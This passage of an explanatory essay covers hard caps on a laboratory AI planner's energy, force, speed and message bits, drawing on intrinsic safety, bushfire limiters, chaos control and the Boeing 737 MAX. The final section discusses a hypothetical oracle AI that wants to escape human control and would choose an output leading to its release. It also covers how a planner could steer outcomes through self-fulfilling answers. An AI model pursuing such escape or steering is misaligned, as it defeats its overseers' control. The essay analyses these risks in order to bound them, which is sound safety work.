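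The standard also specifies which faults engineers must consider. At the strictest level of protection, ia, a circuit must be unable to ignite the gas even with the worst combination of two simultaneous component faults. At level ib, it must withstand one fault. At level ic, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) in its list of changes in the standard's 2023 edition, engineers consider faults only when they assess spark ignition or work out certain electrical limits, including the circuit's maximum output voltage and current.

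The limiter must also act quickly enough. IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2024), an official interpretation of the 2023 edition, rules out relying on one type of resettable fuse to limit current for spark safety. Such a fuse must heat up before it trips, which takes much longer than a spark lasts. The arm's energy tank would also be too coarse, because it allows 0.1 joules in a single step, 5,000 times hydrogen's ignition energy.

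Intrinsic safety is a coarse bound that works. The engineer doesn't need to model how gas drifts around the room or what the sensor's software does, but does need to know which gases could be present. The standard groups gases by how easily they ignite, and a circuit that is safe in the group containing hydrogen and acetylene is also safe in the less sensitive groups. An engineer who designs for the strictest group doesn't have to predict which solvent somebody will open. But the group limits apply to mixtures with air, and fuels ignite much more easily in oxygen, so a leaking oxygen cylinder that the analysis left out could invalidate the certificate.

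### Power lines and dry grass

Victoria, Australia, is making a much larger attempt to keep energy inputs below the level that triggers a release. There, the stored energy is in dry vegetation and the trigger is a fallen power line. After the Black Saturday bushfires of 2009, the state required distributors to install rapid earth fault current limiters (REFCLs) on many of their 22-kilovolt lines. Energy Safe Victoria, the regulator, says that a limiter detects a fault on one of a line's three wires and reduces the energy released there to a level that cannot start a fire. *What is a REFCL?*, by the distributor AusNet, says this can happen within a tenth of a second.

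Under the state's regulations, amended in 2016, the limiter must reduce the wire's voltage to 250 volts within two seconds when a fault has high resistance. When a fault has low resistance, it must reduce the voltage to 1,900 volts within 85 milliseconds and to lower values after that. In tests with a high-resistance fault, the current must not exceed half an ampere, and the square of the current, added up over time, must not exceed 0.10 ampere-squared seconds. Multiplying that second limit by the fault's resistance gives the maximum energy the fault may release. At 25,400 ohms, the resistance that corresponds to half an ampere on these lines, the maximum is about 2,500 joules. That limit would be much too high for hydrogen, but grass and twigs need far more heat to catch fire.

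Trials indicated that the limiters could reduce the risk of power lines starting bushfires by 48 to 60 per cent. The regulator reports that a later review of the first installations, Power Systems Consultants' *REFCL Functional Performance Review* (2022), found that they met this expectation. The Victorian Government's *World Leading Bushfire Safety Tech Installation Complete* has since announced the 45th and final limiter, which serves a line more than 1,000 kilometres long.

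Those percentages show a large benefit but fall well short of a guarantee. The limiter responds when a wire touches the ground or a tree, but not when two wires clash in the wind. Powercor's *Rapid Earth Fault Current Limiters (REFCL)* (2026) explains that when one wire has a fault, the limiter raises the voltage on the other two to keep customers supplied. The higher voltage can break down weak insulation elsewhere on the network and cause a second fault.

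There is little evidence from actual summers. According to Energy Safe Victoria's *Rapid Earth Fault Current Limiter (REFCL) reports*, the regulator planned a further review for 2022 but postponed it to 2025 because the weather had been too mild to test the limiters sufficiently.

### Chaotic systems have no smallest trigger

A cap can stay below the thresholds of acetone vapour and dry grass, but chaotic systems such as the weather have no such threshold. In a chaotic system, a small difference between two starting states grows roughly exponentially, so a difference of size δ becomes about δe^(λt) after time t, where λ is the growth rate. The growth continues until the two states are as different as any two picked at random. Energy conservation still holds, because a storm that develops differently draws its energy from warm air and water.

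Capping the size of an input only delays its effects. In one standard toy model of the atmosphere, a small difference between two states doubles about every 2.1 days. Making the cap a thousand times lower therefore delays the effects by about ten doublings, or three weeks. Lowering it another thousandfold adds three more weeks, and no cap above zero prevents the eventual change.

But a change in the weather isn't necessarily a change for the worse. Opening the laboratory window disturbs the atmosphere, as does the technician's breathing. Weeks later, either disturbance may cause a storm or prevent one, and nobody could have known which to expect. An action chosen without that knowledge has no particular tendency to cause harm. Steering a system means choosing a disturbance for its consequences, which requires precise, up-to-date information about the system.

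Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos* that very small pushes can steer a chaotic system. Such a system keeps passing close to regular cycles but can't stay on them, much as a pencil can't stay balanced on its point. Once the system comes near one of these cycles, their method slightly adjusts a setting, such as a voltage, to bring the system onto the cycle.

For example, take the one-variable system xₙ₊₁ = p·xₙ(1 − xₙ), with the setting p at 3.9. The value x* = 0.744 repeats forever, but a small deviation from it changes sign and grows by a factor of about 1.9 at each step. Raising p by a small amount Δ for one step adds about 0.19Δ to the next value. If x is 0.001 above x*, the next deviation will be about −0.0019 + 0.19Δ, so raising p by 0.01, or about a quarter of one per cent, cancels it.

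If a cap halves the largest allowed change in p, the controller has to wait until x comes twice as close to x*. This takes about twice as long on average, but the method still works. The measurements need to be correspondingly finer, since an error of 0.001 in x would make the correction useless. Ott and colleagues' method doesn't require the system's equations in advance, because it can reconstruct the behaviour from recorded measurements. Two years later, *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the ‘‘butterfly effect’’) to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experiment in which small pushes rapidly moved a physical chaotic system from an arbitrary starting state to a chosen one.

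### Steering simulated weather

More recent work has asked whether the same approach could prevent weather disasters. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz’s butterfly attractor*, used a three-variable model whose path loops around one of two "wings" and switches between them at irregular intervals. Their controller had to keep the simulated weather in one wing without seeing its true state. It worked as follows:

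1. Every 8 time steps, it received noisy measurements and combined them with three running forecasts to estimate the current state.
2. It extended the forecasts by about 300 steps, or four loops.
3. If any forecast switched wings, the controller gave the simulated weather a small push at each of the next 7 steps. The direction came from the difference between a forecast that switched and one that didn't.

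Miyoshi and Sun ran each setting 40 times, for 8,000 steps per run, and counted a run as successful if the weather never left its wing. Pushes of 0.02 to all three variables succeeded in only 5 per cent of runs, but pushes of 0.03 succeeded in 97.5 per cent. Larger pushes were often worse, and at 0.5 the success rate dropped to 52.5 per cent. With a four-loop forecast, pushing a single variable by slightly more than 0.04, about 3 per cent of the typical measurement error, was effective. The controller can work with such small pushes because it keeps measuring and correcting.

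Information mattered more than the strength of the pushes. Random pushes were ineffective, and success rates were very low when the forecast covered less than two and a half loops. Salles, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised neural network for dynamics control under chaotic regime*, repeated the experiment with a different way of estimating the state and obtained comparable or better control.

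Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used a model with 40 variables arranged around a circle of latitude. They defined an extreme event so that about two occurred per simulated year, and ran the model for 100 years at a time. The controller prevented nearly all of these events when it used forecasts of at least four days and moderate pushes. Random pushes did not change the distribution of values from the one without control, which supports the distinction between disturbing a system and steering it. The controller did worse when measurements arrived every 24 hours instead of every 6.

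In that experiment, pushing only the site where the forecast showed an extreme prevented just over 60 per cent of events. Mitsui, Kotsuki and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom–up approach for mitigating extreme events with limited intervention options*, instead used a program to search for the best site. It simulated a push at each of the 40 sites under ten possible current states, 400 forecasts in all, and chose the site whose worst result across the ten states was best. This prevented 94 per cent of extremes with one site at a time and 99.4 per cent with two. Searching let this simple planner make up for a tight limit on where it could act. With the opposite goal, the same search would look for pushes that cause extremes.

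All of these controllers have a perfect model, which a planner in the real world would lack. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one, and that it cannot work if the model fails to predict extremes. Controlling more realistic simulations also takes much larger pushes. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) weakened an idealized tropical cyclone by removing water vapour near the sea surface about 250 kilometres from its centre, choosing a new location every hour for three days.

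The area treated at any one time could be smaller than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier proposal. But each treatment removed about half a gram of vapour per kilogram of air in a layer roughly 500 metres deep. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that is some 300,000 tonnes of water, and the version of the scheme that intervened least failed to weaken the storm. Sawada and colleagues do not claim that cyclones are controllable in practice. In *Control simulation experiments using a differentiable global climate model*, Nakano, Nasuno and Kodama (2026) adjusted air temperatures in a model of Typhoon Jebi, which struck Japan in 2018, until the forecast approached a chosen target. Their result shows that a computer can find suitable changes within a model, but not that anyone could make them in the real atmosphere.

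There is also a limit on how long a local intervention can last. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, considers a controller that acts only within a small target region. Deviations from the desired weather keep growing outside the region and flow back in. Write γ for how fast the controller suppresses deviations inside, b for how strongly the outside affects the inside, and r for the starting deviation inside divided by the one outside. When γ is large, control lasts for about

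T ≈ (1/λ) · ln( (γ + λ)r / b ).

Because of the logarithm, doubling the quantity in brackets adds only one doubling time, however strong the controller already is. In simulations with 100 pairs of trajectories, control in the region always failed eventually, and how long it lasted varied greatly between pairs, even with identical equipment.

Random disturbances can also help a cap prevent steering. *Partial control of chaos* (2018), a study of the same three-variable model, reports that a controller could keep the system out of an unwanted region with corrections of at most 0.055, although random disturbances reached 0.080. About 0.055 was the lowest correction limit that guaranteed this. Miyoshi and Sun's success rate also fell sharply between correction sizes of 0.03 and 0.02. A cap below such a threshold could prevent reliable steering while still allowing harmless disturbances. However,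 both thresholds came from a fully known model with a known level of noise, and nobody has a comparable figure for the real atmosphere.

### Listing the stores and removing them

One response is to find the dangerous stores and remove them. Laboratories already do this when they lock solvents in a cabinet and keep heavy glassware off high shelves. In terms of f(C), each removal raises the smallest remaining trigger. With the bottle and its vapour gone, the smallest trigger on the bench is the flask's 0.15 joules. If the technician puts the flask on the floor and every remaining trigger exceeds 5 joules, then f(5) = 5 and the arm's cap works as intended.

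Listing the energy stores in the surroundings is much less work than building a full world model. The list needs an upper estimate of the energy in each store and a lower estimate of the energy needed to trigger its release, but nobody has to predict how the arm might reach it. An experienced safety officer could probably write a good list for stores like fuel, compressed gas and raised weights.

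The list still has to be complete, and the vapour was dangerous because somebody had left it out of the model. Missing a small store may not matter much, but missing a small trigger can raise the bound from 5 joules to 20 million. The list must also stay correct as the planner works. An arm that lifts twenty half-kilogram loads onto a high shelf, using 4.9 joules each time, creates a new store of about 98 joules without exceeding its cap per movement. It could also unscrew the lid of a sealed bottle of solvent, which adds no energy to the solvent but lets a spark ignite it without the glass first having to be broken. The list therefore has to cover every arrangement that the arm could bring about, and working those out requires some of the modelling that the cap was meant to avoid.

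Some energy stores also have to stay in place. The vials may need solvent, the hot plate needs mains power, and the technician, who may act on a text message, has to be there. A second cap on spark energy may be enough for the solvent. Nobody can remove the atmosphere, so protection against a planner deliberately steering it has to come from limiting what the planner knows or how precisely it can act.

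## What do limits on force, speed and control authority add?

An energy cap doesn't stop a gripper from squeezing a finger it has already clamped. A stationary gripper delivers no power, so it can squeeze for an hour without using any of the arm's 5 joules. An energy cap also does little to limit how far things travel, since a trolley with good bearings can cross the laboratory on a fraction of a joule. A force limit restricts how hard the gripper can squeeze, and a speed limit gives people time to catch the trolley. Both can be built into the hardware. For example, a small motor can't push harder than its maximum, whatever the planner commands.

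### Four limits on an actuator

An actuator is a device that turns commands into movement, such as an electric motor or a hydraulic ram. Engineers describe its limits in four ways:

- Saturation means that the output stops rising once it reaches the actuator's maximum. A motor that saturates at 10 newtons delivers 10 newtons when the planner asks for 1,000.
- The rate limit is the fastest that the output can change, such as 20 newtons per second.
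- Bandwidth is the highest frequency at which the actuator still follows a command reasonably well. The usual convention puts it where the response has dropped to about 71 per cent of its size for slow commands.
- Control authority is the largest force, speed or deflection that the controller is physically able to command.

Bandwidth gives the least protection, because it weakens only rapid commands. A slow, steady push gets through in full.

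A US Navy training manual shows the difference between limited authority and a limited rate. In *Helicopter Automatic Flight Control System Panel*, the stabilising system can move the flight controls through only 10 per cent of their travel, 5 per cent for each of its two units. The autopilot can move them through their full travel, but *Attitude And Airspeed Hold* gives its rate limit as 10 per cent per second. A fault in the stabilising system could have a small effect almost at once. A fault in the autopilot would take ten seconds to drive the controls from one end to the other, so a pilot who reacts after three seconds has at most 30 per cent of the travel to undo.

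### How far the arm can move something

If nothing moves faster than v, nothing travels further than vt in time t. An arm limited to 0.25 metres per second needs at least four seconds to reach a technician standing a metre away.

For a force cap, suppose that a force of at most F pushes a mass m that starts at rest. The acceleration is at most F/m, so the speed after time t is at most (F/m)t. Adding up the speed over time gives

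distance ≤ ½(F/m)t².

A 10-newton push can therefore move the 2-kilogram steel block at most 2.5 metres in the first second, and about 62 centimetres in the first half-second. If the force must also build up from zero at no more than R newtons per second, the bound on distance after t seconds becomes Rt³/(6m). With R = 20, the block moves at most 21 centimetres in the first half-second. A rate limit helps most just after something goes wrong, before the technician can react.

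A machine's reachable set is the set of states it can get to in a given time. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) uses such sets to catch faulty plans before a robot carries them out. A monitor rejects any plan that includes a predicted state outside the reachable set, because no permitted command could produce that state. An overestimate of the set is good enough, because any state outside the overestimate is also outside the real set. If every harmful state is outside the overestimate, the same reasoning proves that the machine cannot reach one in that time.

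Or's experiments, in which a robot pushes an object across a surface, also show that such limits are a weak test by themselves, because many faulty proposals involve only movements well within the robot's limits. Checks on the predicted path alone scored 0.592 at telling faulty proposals from sound ones, where guessing scores 0.5. The full monitor, which also compared each action with its predicted result, scored 0.957.

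### An instability that the model leaves out

The force bound assumes that nothing else pushes the block. Friction only shortens the distance, but some surroundings amplify what the planner does. Suppose that a flask on the hot plate contains a reaction that gives off heat and speeds up as it warms, while the world model treats the contents as water. Let x be the temperature above its intended value, and let u be the change in heating that the planner commands, at most U in either direction. For small changes, the flask roughly follows

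dx/dt = ax + u,

where a is positive because extra warmth produces more heat. By time t, the effect of a command given at time s has grown by a factor of e^(a(t−s)). The planner therefore gets furthest from x = 0 by applying U the whole time, which gives

x(t) = (U/a)(e^(at) − 1).

With a = 1, U = 1 and t = 10, this is about 22,000. If the flask neither amplified nor lost heat (a = 0), the same commands would give x = 10. If it lost heat to the room (a = −1), x would never exceed 1. The cap on u is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from a property that the model omits. A real flask would run out of reactants or burst long before x reached 22,000, but not before the harm had occurred.

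As with chaotic weather, a tighter cap only delays the growth of x. Keeping x below 10 for the whole period would require a U of about 0.00045.

A tight cap also makes recovery harder. Once ax exceeds U, even full cooling can't bring the temperature back down. With a = 1 and U = 1, a full push in the wrong direction passes that point after 0.69 units of time, and then somebody with more authority has to intervene. Suppose that this person can apply up to H and reacts after a delay T, while the planner keeps pushing with U. By then x has reached (U/a)(e^(aT) − 1). The intervention works only if H − U is greater than ax, which simplifies to

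H > U·e^(aT).

When a = 0, the person only needs more authority than the planner. When a = 1 and the delay is 3, the person needs 20 times the planner's authority. A designer can therefore weaken the planner or shorten the delay, but needs a rough upper bound on a to tell whether either is enough.

### Robots that work beside people

Factories already use limits on force and speed to let people work close to robots. The main reference used to be ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. Its contents are now in the two-part standard ISO 10218, according to the first part of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). IBF Solutions, a consultancy, lists three arrangements: a person guides the arm by hand, the robot monitors its speed and distance from people, or the robot may touch people only within limits on power and force.

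The second arrangement applies the speed bound. If a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second and the arm takes half a second to stop, it has to begin stopping while the person is still 0.8 metres away, plus the distance the arm travels as it stops.

For the third arrangement, ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for each part of the body. A robot may squeeze a hand or press on a chest with up to 140 newtons, and a brief blow may reach twice that. Separate limits on pressure draw on a University of Mainz study, in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on 100 adults' bodies and recorded when pain began. Pain begins well before injury, which leaves some room for error. However, the volunteers were healthy adults, and ISO 10218 covers only workplaces that exclude the public.

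To get from a force limit to a speed limit, the specification treats the body part as a mass on a spring of stiffness k. Let m be the mass of the body part and M the effective mass of the robot, which is half its moving parts plus its load. The collision energy is ½μv², where μ = mM/(m + M), and the spring stores F²/(2k) when the force reaches F. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

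v = F/√(μk).

The table applies this to an arm with 4 kilograms of moving parts, using the specification's values for the body and the 280-newton limit for a brief blow.

| Body part | Top speed with a 0.5 kg load | Top speed with a 10 kg load |
|---|---|---|
| Hand (0.6 kg, 75,000 N/m) | 1.47 m/s | 1.35 m/s |
| Chest (40 kg, 25,000 N/m) | 1.15 m/s | 0.58 m/s |

Near somebody's chest, the heavier load halves the permitted speed. Near a free hand, the load hardly affects the permitted speed, because the hand is so light that the robot knocks it aside. If the hand is trapped against the bench, the 140-newton limit for squeezing also applies.

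These limits are much stricter than the laboratory's energy cap. A hand absorbs only about half a joule before the force reaches 280 newtons, so an arm that stays within 5 joules per movement could still strike a hand painfully.

The 2025 standard also sets lower requirements for weak robots. According to IDEC, which sells industrial safety equipment, a robot's class depends on its mass, maximum force and maximum speed. IBF Solutions says Class I covers very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and that their control systems have to meet lower requirements. This is a coarse bound, since a robot's physical weakness partly makes up for less reliable controls. But IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall into Class II, where the usual requirements apply.

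A robot arm with little force can still injure someone if it holds a sharp tool. ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because collaboration depends on the whole application, including the tool and the task, not just the robot.

Humanoid robots are harder to make safe this way because they can fall over. A standing robot is unstable in the same way as the flask. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, a small uncorrected lean grows at a rate of about √(9.8/0.9), or 3.3 per second, so it doubles roughly every fifth of a second. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules, and limiting joint force doesn't reduce that energy. Cutting the power, a standard emergency response for an arm on a bench, would make the robot fall. In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively.

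### Autopilots that a pilot can overpower

Aviation regulators require that the pilot can overcome a bad autopilot command, and don't try to show that every command will be sensible. For large helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* (2024) requires that one pilot be able to overpower the system. The manufacturer Robinson Helicopter (2023) describes a helicopter autopilot that the pilot can overpower with a few pounds of force on the stick.

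*Automatic-pilot System*, older European guidance for large aeroplanes from the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA, a forerunner of EASA), gave detailed figures. Testers fed the autopilot the most critical failure signal that the manufacturer had not shown to be extremely unlikely. In climb, cruise and descent, the pilot then waited three seconds after noticing the problem before responding. Throughout, the forces on the aeroplane had to stay between weightlessness and twice normal gravity, and its bank angle could not exceed 60 degrees. If the control wheel had no quick-disconnect button, the pilot had to be able to overpower the autopilot with at most 50 pounds of force in pitch (about 220 newtons), 30 pounds in roll and 150 pounds on the rudder pedals.

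In the flask calculation, the three seconds would be T and the pilot's strength would set H. The testers didn't need to know a, because they flew the aeroplane and measured what happened. This is a sound way to handle an unknown instability, but the result applies only to the conditions they tested.

Current American guidance, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), recommends that an autopilot disengage when a pilot applies significant force, and mentions 25 pounds as a suitable level on some aircraft. The FAA also notes that if a pilot pushes less hard for some time, the automatic trim, which adjusts the aeroplane's balance, could gradually work against the pilot, and the aeroplane could then move sharply when the autopilot disengages. The underlying rule, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, prohibits an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew overrides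 it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand. Boeing added it because the aeroplane's larger engines made the control column feel too light when the nose was high. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail that pivots as a whole. Pilots raise and lower the nose with the elevators, hinged surfaces behind the stabilizer. They trim the aeroplane by setting the stabilizer so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing the column.

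According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, the company raised this limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 degrees at high speed, where the same movement has a larger effect. Boeing kept the hazard rating at "major", the second-lowest of four levels, so it didn't have to do the more rigorous failure analyses. The report is inconsistent about whether Boeing had tried the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator.

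The limit applied to each activation, and nothing limited the number of activations. When a pilot used the electric trim switches, MCAS reset. If the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. In its 2020 review of the aeroplane, the FAA found that these commands took no account of the stabilizer's current position. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but judged them "no worse than" a single one, because they assumed pilots would trim the aeroplane back each time.

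If each activation adds δ degrees and the pilot reverses only r of them, the stabilizer is n(δ − r) degrees out of position after n activations. For example, with δ = 2.5 and r = 1.5, five activations leave it 5 degrees out, twice the supposed limit of 2.5. The only firm bound was the stabilizer's full range of travel, about 17 degrees.

On the Lion Air flight, the captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after the first activation began, but MCAS kept moving the stabilizer for 10 seconds. Pulling back normally interrupts nose-down trim on a 737. Boeing had disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work against the column. After repeated activations, the flight recorder showed 103 pounds of force on the controls, and the crew could no longer hold altitude. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds, for a short time and with both hands.

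A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before, and landed safely after switching off the stabilizer's electric trim. KNKT found that this crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognize and understand the problem. Pilots may respond to a sudden movement within three seconds, but they can take much longer to work out why it keeps happening.

In the Federal Register (2020), the FAA ordered airlines to install new flight control software. MCAS now compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once each time the nose rises too high, and it stops if the stabilizer passes a set position. Unlike the old limit, this cap on position holds no matter how many commands the software issues. According to the FAA's review, the cap leaves enough elevator movement for the pilots to control the aeroplane with the column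 alone. Boeing could work out where to set the cap because it had a detailed, flight-tested model of how the aeroplane responds. The designer of a laboratory planner would need comparable knowledge of whatever the arm might move.

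## What does a cap on the number of bits emitted guarantee?

Caps on energy, force and speed restrict the laboratory's arm, but the planner also sends text messages to the staff. Although transmitting a text takes some energy, physics allows so much communication per joule that an energy cap is useless for limiting the messages. A designer who wants to limit them has to count the bits, and the resulting guarantee relies on probability theory and very little physics.

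### How many bits a joule can carry

At room temperature, sending a bit through thermal noise takes in principle about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. A 160-character text message contains 1,120 bits, so with a perfectly efficient transmitter, the planner could send roughly 300 million billion such messages with one joule.

This figure follows from the Shannon–Hartley formula for channel capacity, the greatest number of bits per second that a channel can carry reliably. Claude Shannon set out the theory behind it in 1949, in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*. The formula is

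C = W · log₂(1 + P/N),

where W is the width of the channel's frequency band in hertz, P is the power of the received signal and N is the power of the noise. It assumes that the noise simply adds to the signal and follows a bell curve. At any rate below C, a good enough code can make errors as rare as the sender likes. Above C, no code can.

Thermal noise has power N = kTW, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Since log₂(1 + x) never exceeds x/ln 2,

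C ≤ W · P/(kTW · ln 2) = P/(kT ln 2).

Each bit needs at least kT ln 2 of signal energy, which is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. A channel with a very wide frequency band comes close to this minimum.

Physicists have argued about whether sending a bit must use up a minimum amount of energy. *Dynamical Landauer principle* (2025) proves that, apart from small error terms, a channel can transmit n bits if and only if it can transmit n × kT ln 2 of energy. But *Thermodynamic efficiency of communication channels* (2026) recounts that Rolf Landauer pointed out that the signal's energy need not turn into heat along the way, and argued that there is no fundamental minimum on the energy that communication uses up. Real channels do use up a significant amount of energy, partly because switching between symbols wastes some. A designer could measure how many joules a particular transmitter uses per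 bit and calculate a limit from that, but the limit would fail as soon as somebody installed a more efficient transmitter.

The Shannon–Hartley formula gives a true upper limit on bits per second, but changing the signal's power is a poor way to adjust that limit. A telephone line with a 4,000-hertz band and a signal 100 times as strong as the noise can carry about 26,600 bits per second. Cutting the signal's power to a tenth still allows about 13,800. Reducing the limit to one bit per second would require cutting the original power by a factor of nearly 600,000. In a computer, a gate that passes a fixed number of bits and then closes is much simpler.

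### The counting bound

If the gate passes b bits, the planner can send at most 2ᵇ different messages. This limits the chance of harm, even for a planner that knows things its designers left out of the world model.

Let z stand for the circumstances when the message arrives, including all the omitted variables. Some messages are harmful in some circumstances and harmless in others. Write pₘ for the chance that message m would be harmful in circumstances picked at random, and p̄ for the average of these chances over all 2ᵇ messages. Now let the planner choose its message by any rule, including one that uses exact knowledge of z. If harm follows, then at least one of the 2ᵇ messages must have been harmful in those circumstances. The chance that at least one of several things is true is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so

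chance of harm ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … = 2ᵇ · p̄.

The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works. However many plans the planner compares, if it can emit only one of 2ᵇ possible messages, its search can raise the chance of harm to at most 2ᵇ times the chance from a randomly chosen message.

Statisticians use the same argument. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) consider an analyst who runs a series of tests on one set of data, choosing each in light of earlier results. Any test chosen in advance would mislead with probability at most β, but that guarantee no longer applies once earlier results influence the choice. If k bits are enough to describe all the earlier results, those results can lead the analyst to at most 2ᵏ different tests, so the chance that the next test misleads is at most 2ᵏβ. Dwork and colleagues point out that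 this bound requires no assumption about how the data are distributed. In the laboratory, the circumstances z correspond to the data, and the message corresponds to the earlier results.

The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a laboratory gas valve opens when it receives a 20-bit code that changes at random every day. A random message opens the valve about one time in a million. A planner that has found out the code opens it every time, which matches the bound of 2²⁰ × 1/2²⁰ = 1. In other cases the bound is far too high. If a technician is so tired that any text would cause a mistake, the planner's choice makes no difference, and the chance of harm is just p̄.

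The count has to include everything the planner can vary, including the option of sending nothing. If the planner can also choose the second within an hour at which to send a text, it has 3,600 times as many options, which adds nearly 12 bits. If it can use the arm to unscrew the solvent bottle before it texts the technician, it is partly choosing z, which the proof assumes it can't do.

### How many trials it takes

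The bound is only useful if somebody knows that p̄ is small. One way to test this is to send randomly chosen messages in ordinary working conditions and see whether any cause harm. If the average chance of harm is p̄, the chance that n trials are all harmless is (1 − p̄)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np̄). This upper limit falls to 5 per cent when np̄ is about 3, so n harmless trials show, at 95 per cent confidence, that p̄ is below about 3/n.

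Suppose the laboratory allows 20 bits and accepts a one-in-a-million chance of harm. There are 1,048,576 possible messages, so the average message must be harmful less than once in 10¹² uses. Showing this would take about 3 × 10¹² trials without a failure, or about 100,000 years at one trial per second.

The laboratory can also calculate the cap from the number of trials. A million failure-free trials show that p̄ is below about three in a million. If the laboratory accepts a 1 per cent chance of harm, it can allow about 3,300 different messages, enough for a cap of 11 whole bits. The table gives the number of failure-free trials needed for several caps.

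| Cap | Possible messages | Trials for a 1% chance of harm | Trials for a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 600 | 6 million |
| 5 bits | 32 | 9,600 | 96 million |
| 11 bits | 2,048 | 610,000 | 6.1 billion |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 310 million | 3.1 trillion |

Every extra bit doubles the number of trials. For a full 160-character text, the number of possible messages has more than 300 digits, which is far too many to test. Testers can do better by giving ordinary messages more weight than strange ones, but this requires a trusted baseline instead of a plain count.

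A confidence level of 95 per cent also seems low when the tolerance is one in a million. If the messages were slightly more dangerous than the limit allows, the full set of trials would still produce no failures about one time in twenty. Cutting that chance to one in a million would take 4.6 times as many trials.

The guarantee assumes that the trials resemble deployment. If no set of circumstances is more than r times as likely in deployment as in the trials, the bound becomes r · 2ᵇ · p̄. For example, if technicians are short of sleep three times as often in deployment, and no other conditions are more than three times as common, then r is 3 and the bound triples, which weakens the guarantee modestly. But if a fire alarm could occur in deployment and never occurred in the trials, no finite r is large enough, so there is no guarantee.

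The testers don't have to list the omitted variables, which is an advantage over a world model, but they do have to sample them. They could do so in a few thousand trials in a working laboratory, though each failure would harm someone. Trillions of trials would require simulated technicians, and the simulation would be another world model that omits variables too.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

With 11 bits, the laboratory can also read every possible message, which is a more direct check than random trials. A gate that passes 11 bits lets the planner choose from a list of 2,048 prepared sentences of any length. At one minute per sentence, a safety officer could check the whole list in 34 hours. Checking the list for a 20-bit gate would take nearly nine working years.

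An AI that can only answer questions is called an oracle, and Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed limiting one in this way. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape human control, and has at least one possible output that would lead to its release. Without restrictions, it would choose that output. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list L that contains no such output, so it cannot escape this way even though it wants to. In the most extreme version, the list is just "yes" and "no".

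For questions that need freer answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the size of the shortest dangerous message, and allowing only messages shorter than K. K is the general argument's threshold D, measured in bits. The logic is sound, but nobody has a method for finding K, which depends heavily on what the reader already has. For example, the effect of a very short message like "Do it the way page 212 describes" depends on what page 212 contains.

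The oracle must also optimize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise, it might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Several oracles that each answer part of one question raise the same problem.

Even a short list of safe-looking answers leaves the problem of self-fulfilling answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an oracle that names the company whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is

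R = (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r is the chosen company's final rank. The best company earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0.

Suppose the shares of three companies, A, B and C, would rise by 3, 2 and 1 per cent if the oracle gave no answer. If naming a company adds only half a point to its rise, A is still the only answer that earns full reward. But if investors rush to buy whatever the oracle names, and this adds 5 points, whichever company it names will rise the most. All three answers are then correct, and the oracle can choose among them for some other reason. Its choice determines where the investors' money goes, even though naming one of three companies takes only 1.6 bits.

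Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer is the same as it would have been if the oracle had given a blank one. The question about shares meets this condition when investors react mildly, but not when they rush. To tell which case applies, somebody has to predict how readers will react, which the cap was partly meant to avoid.

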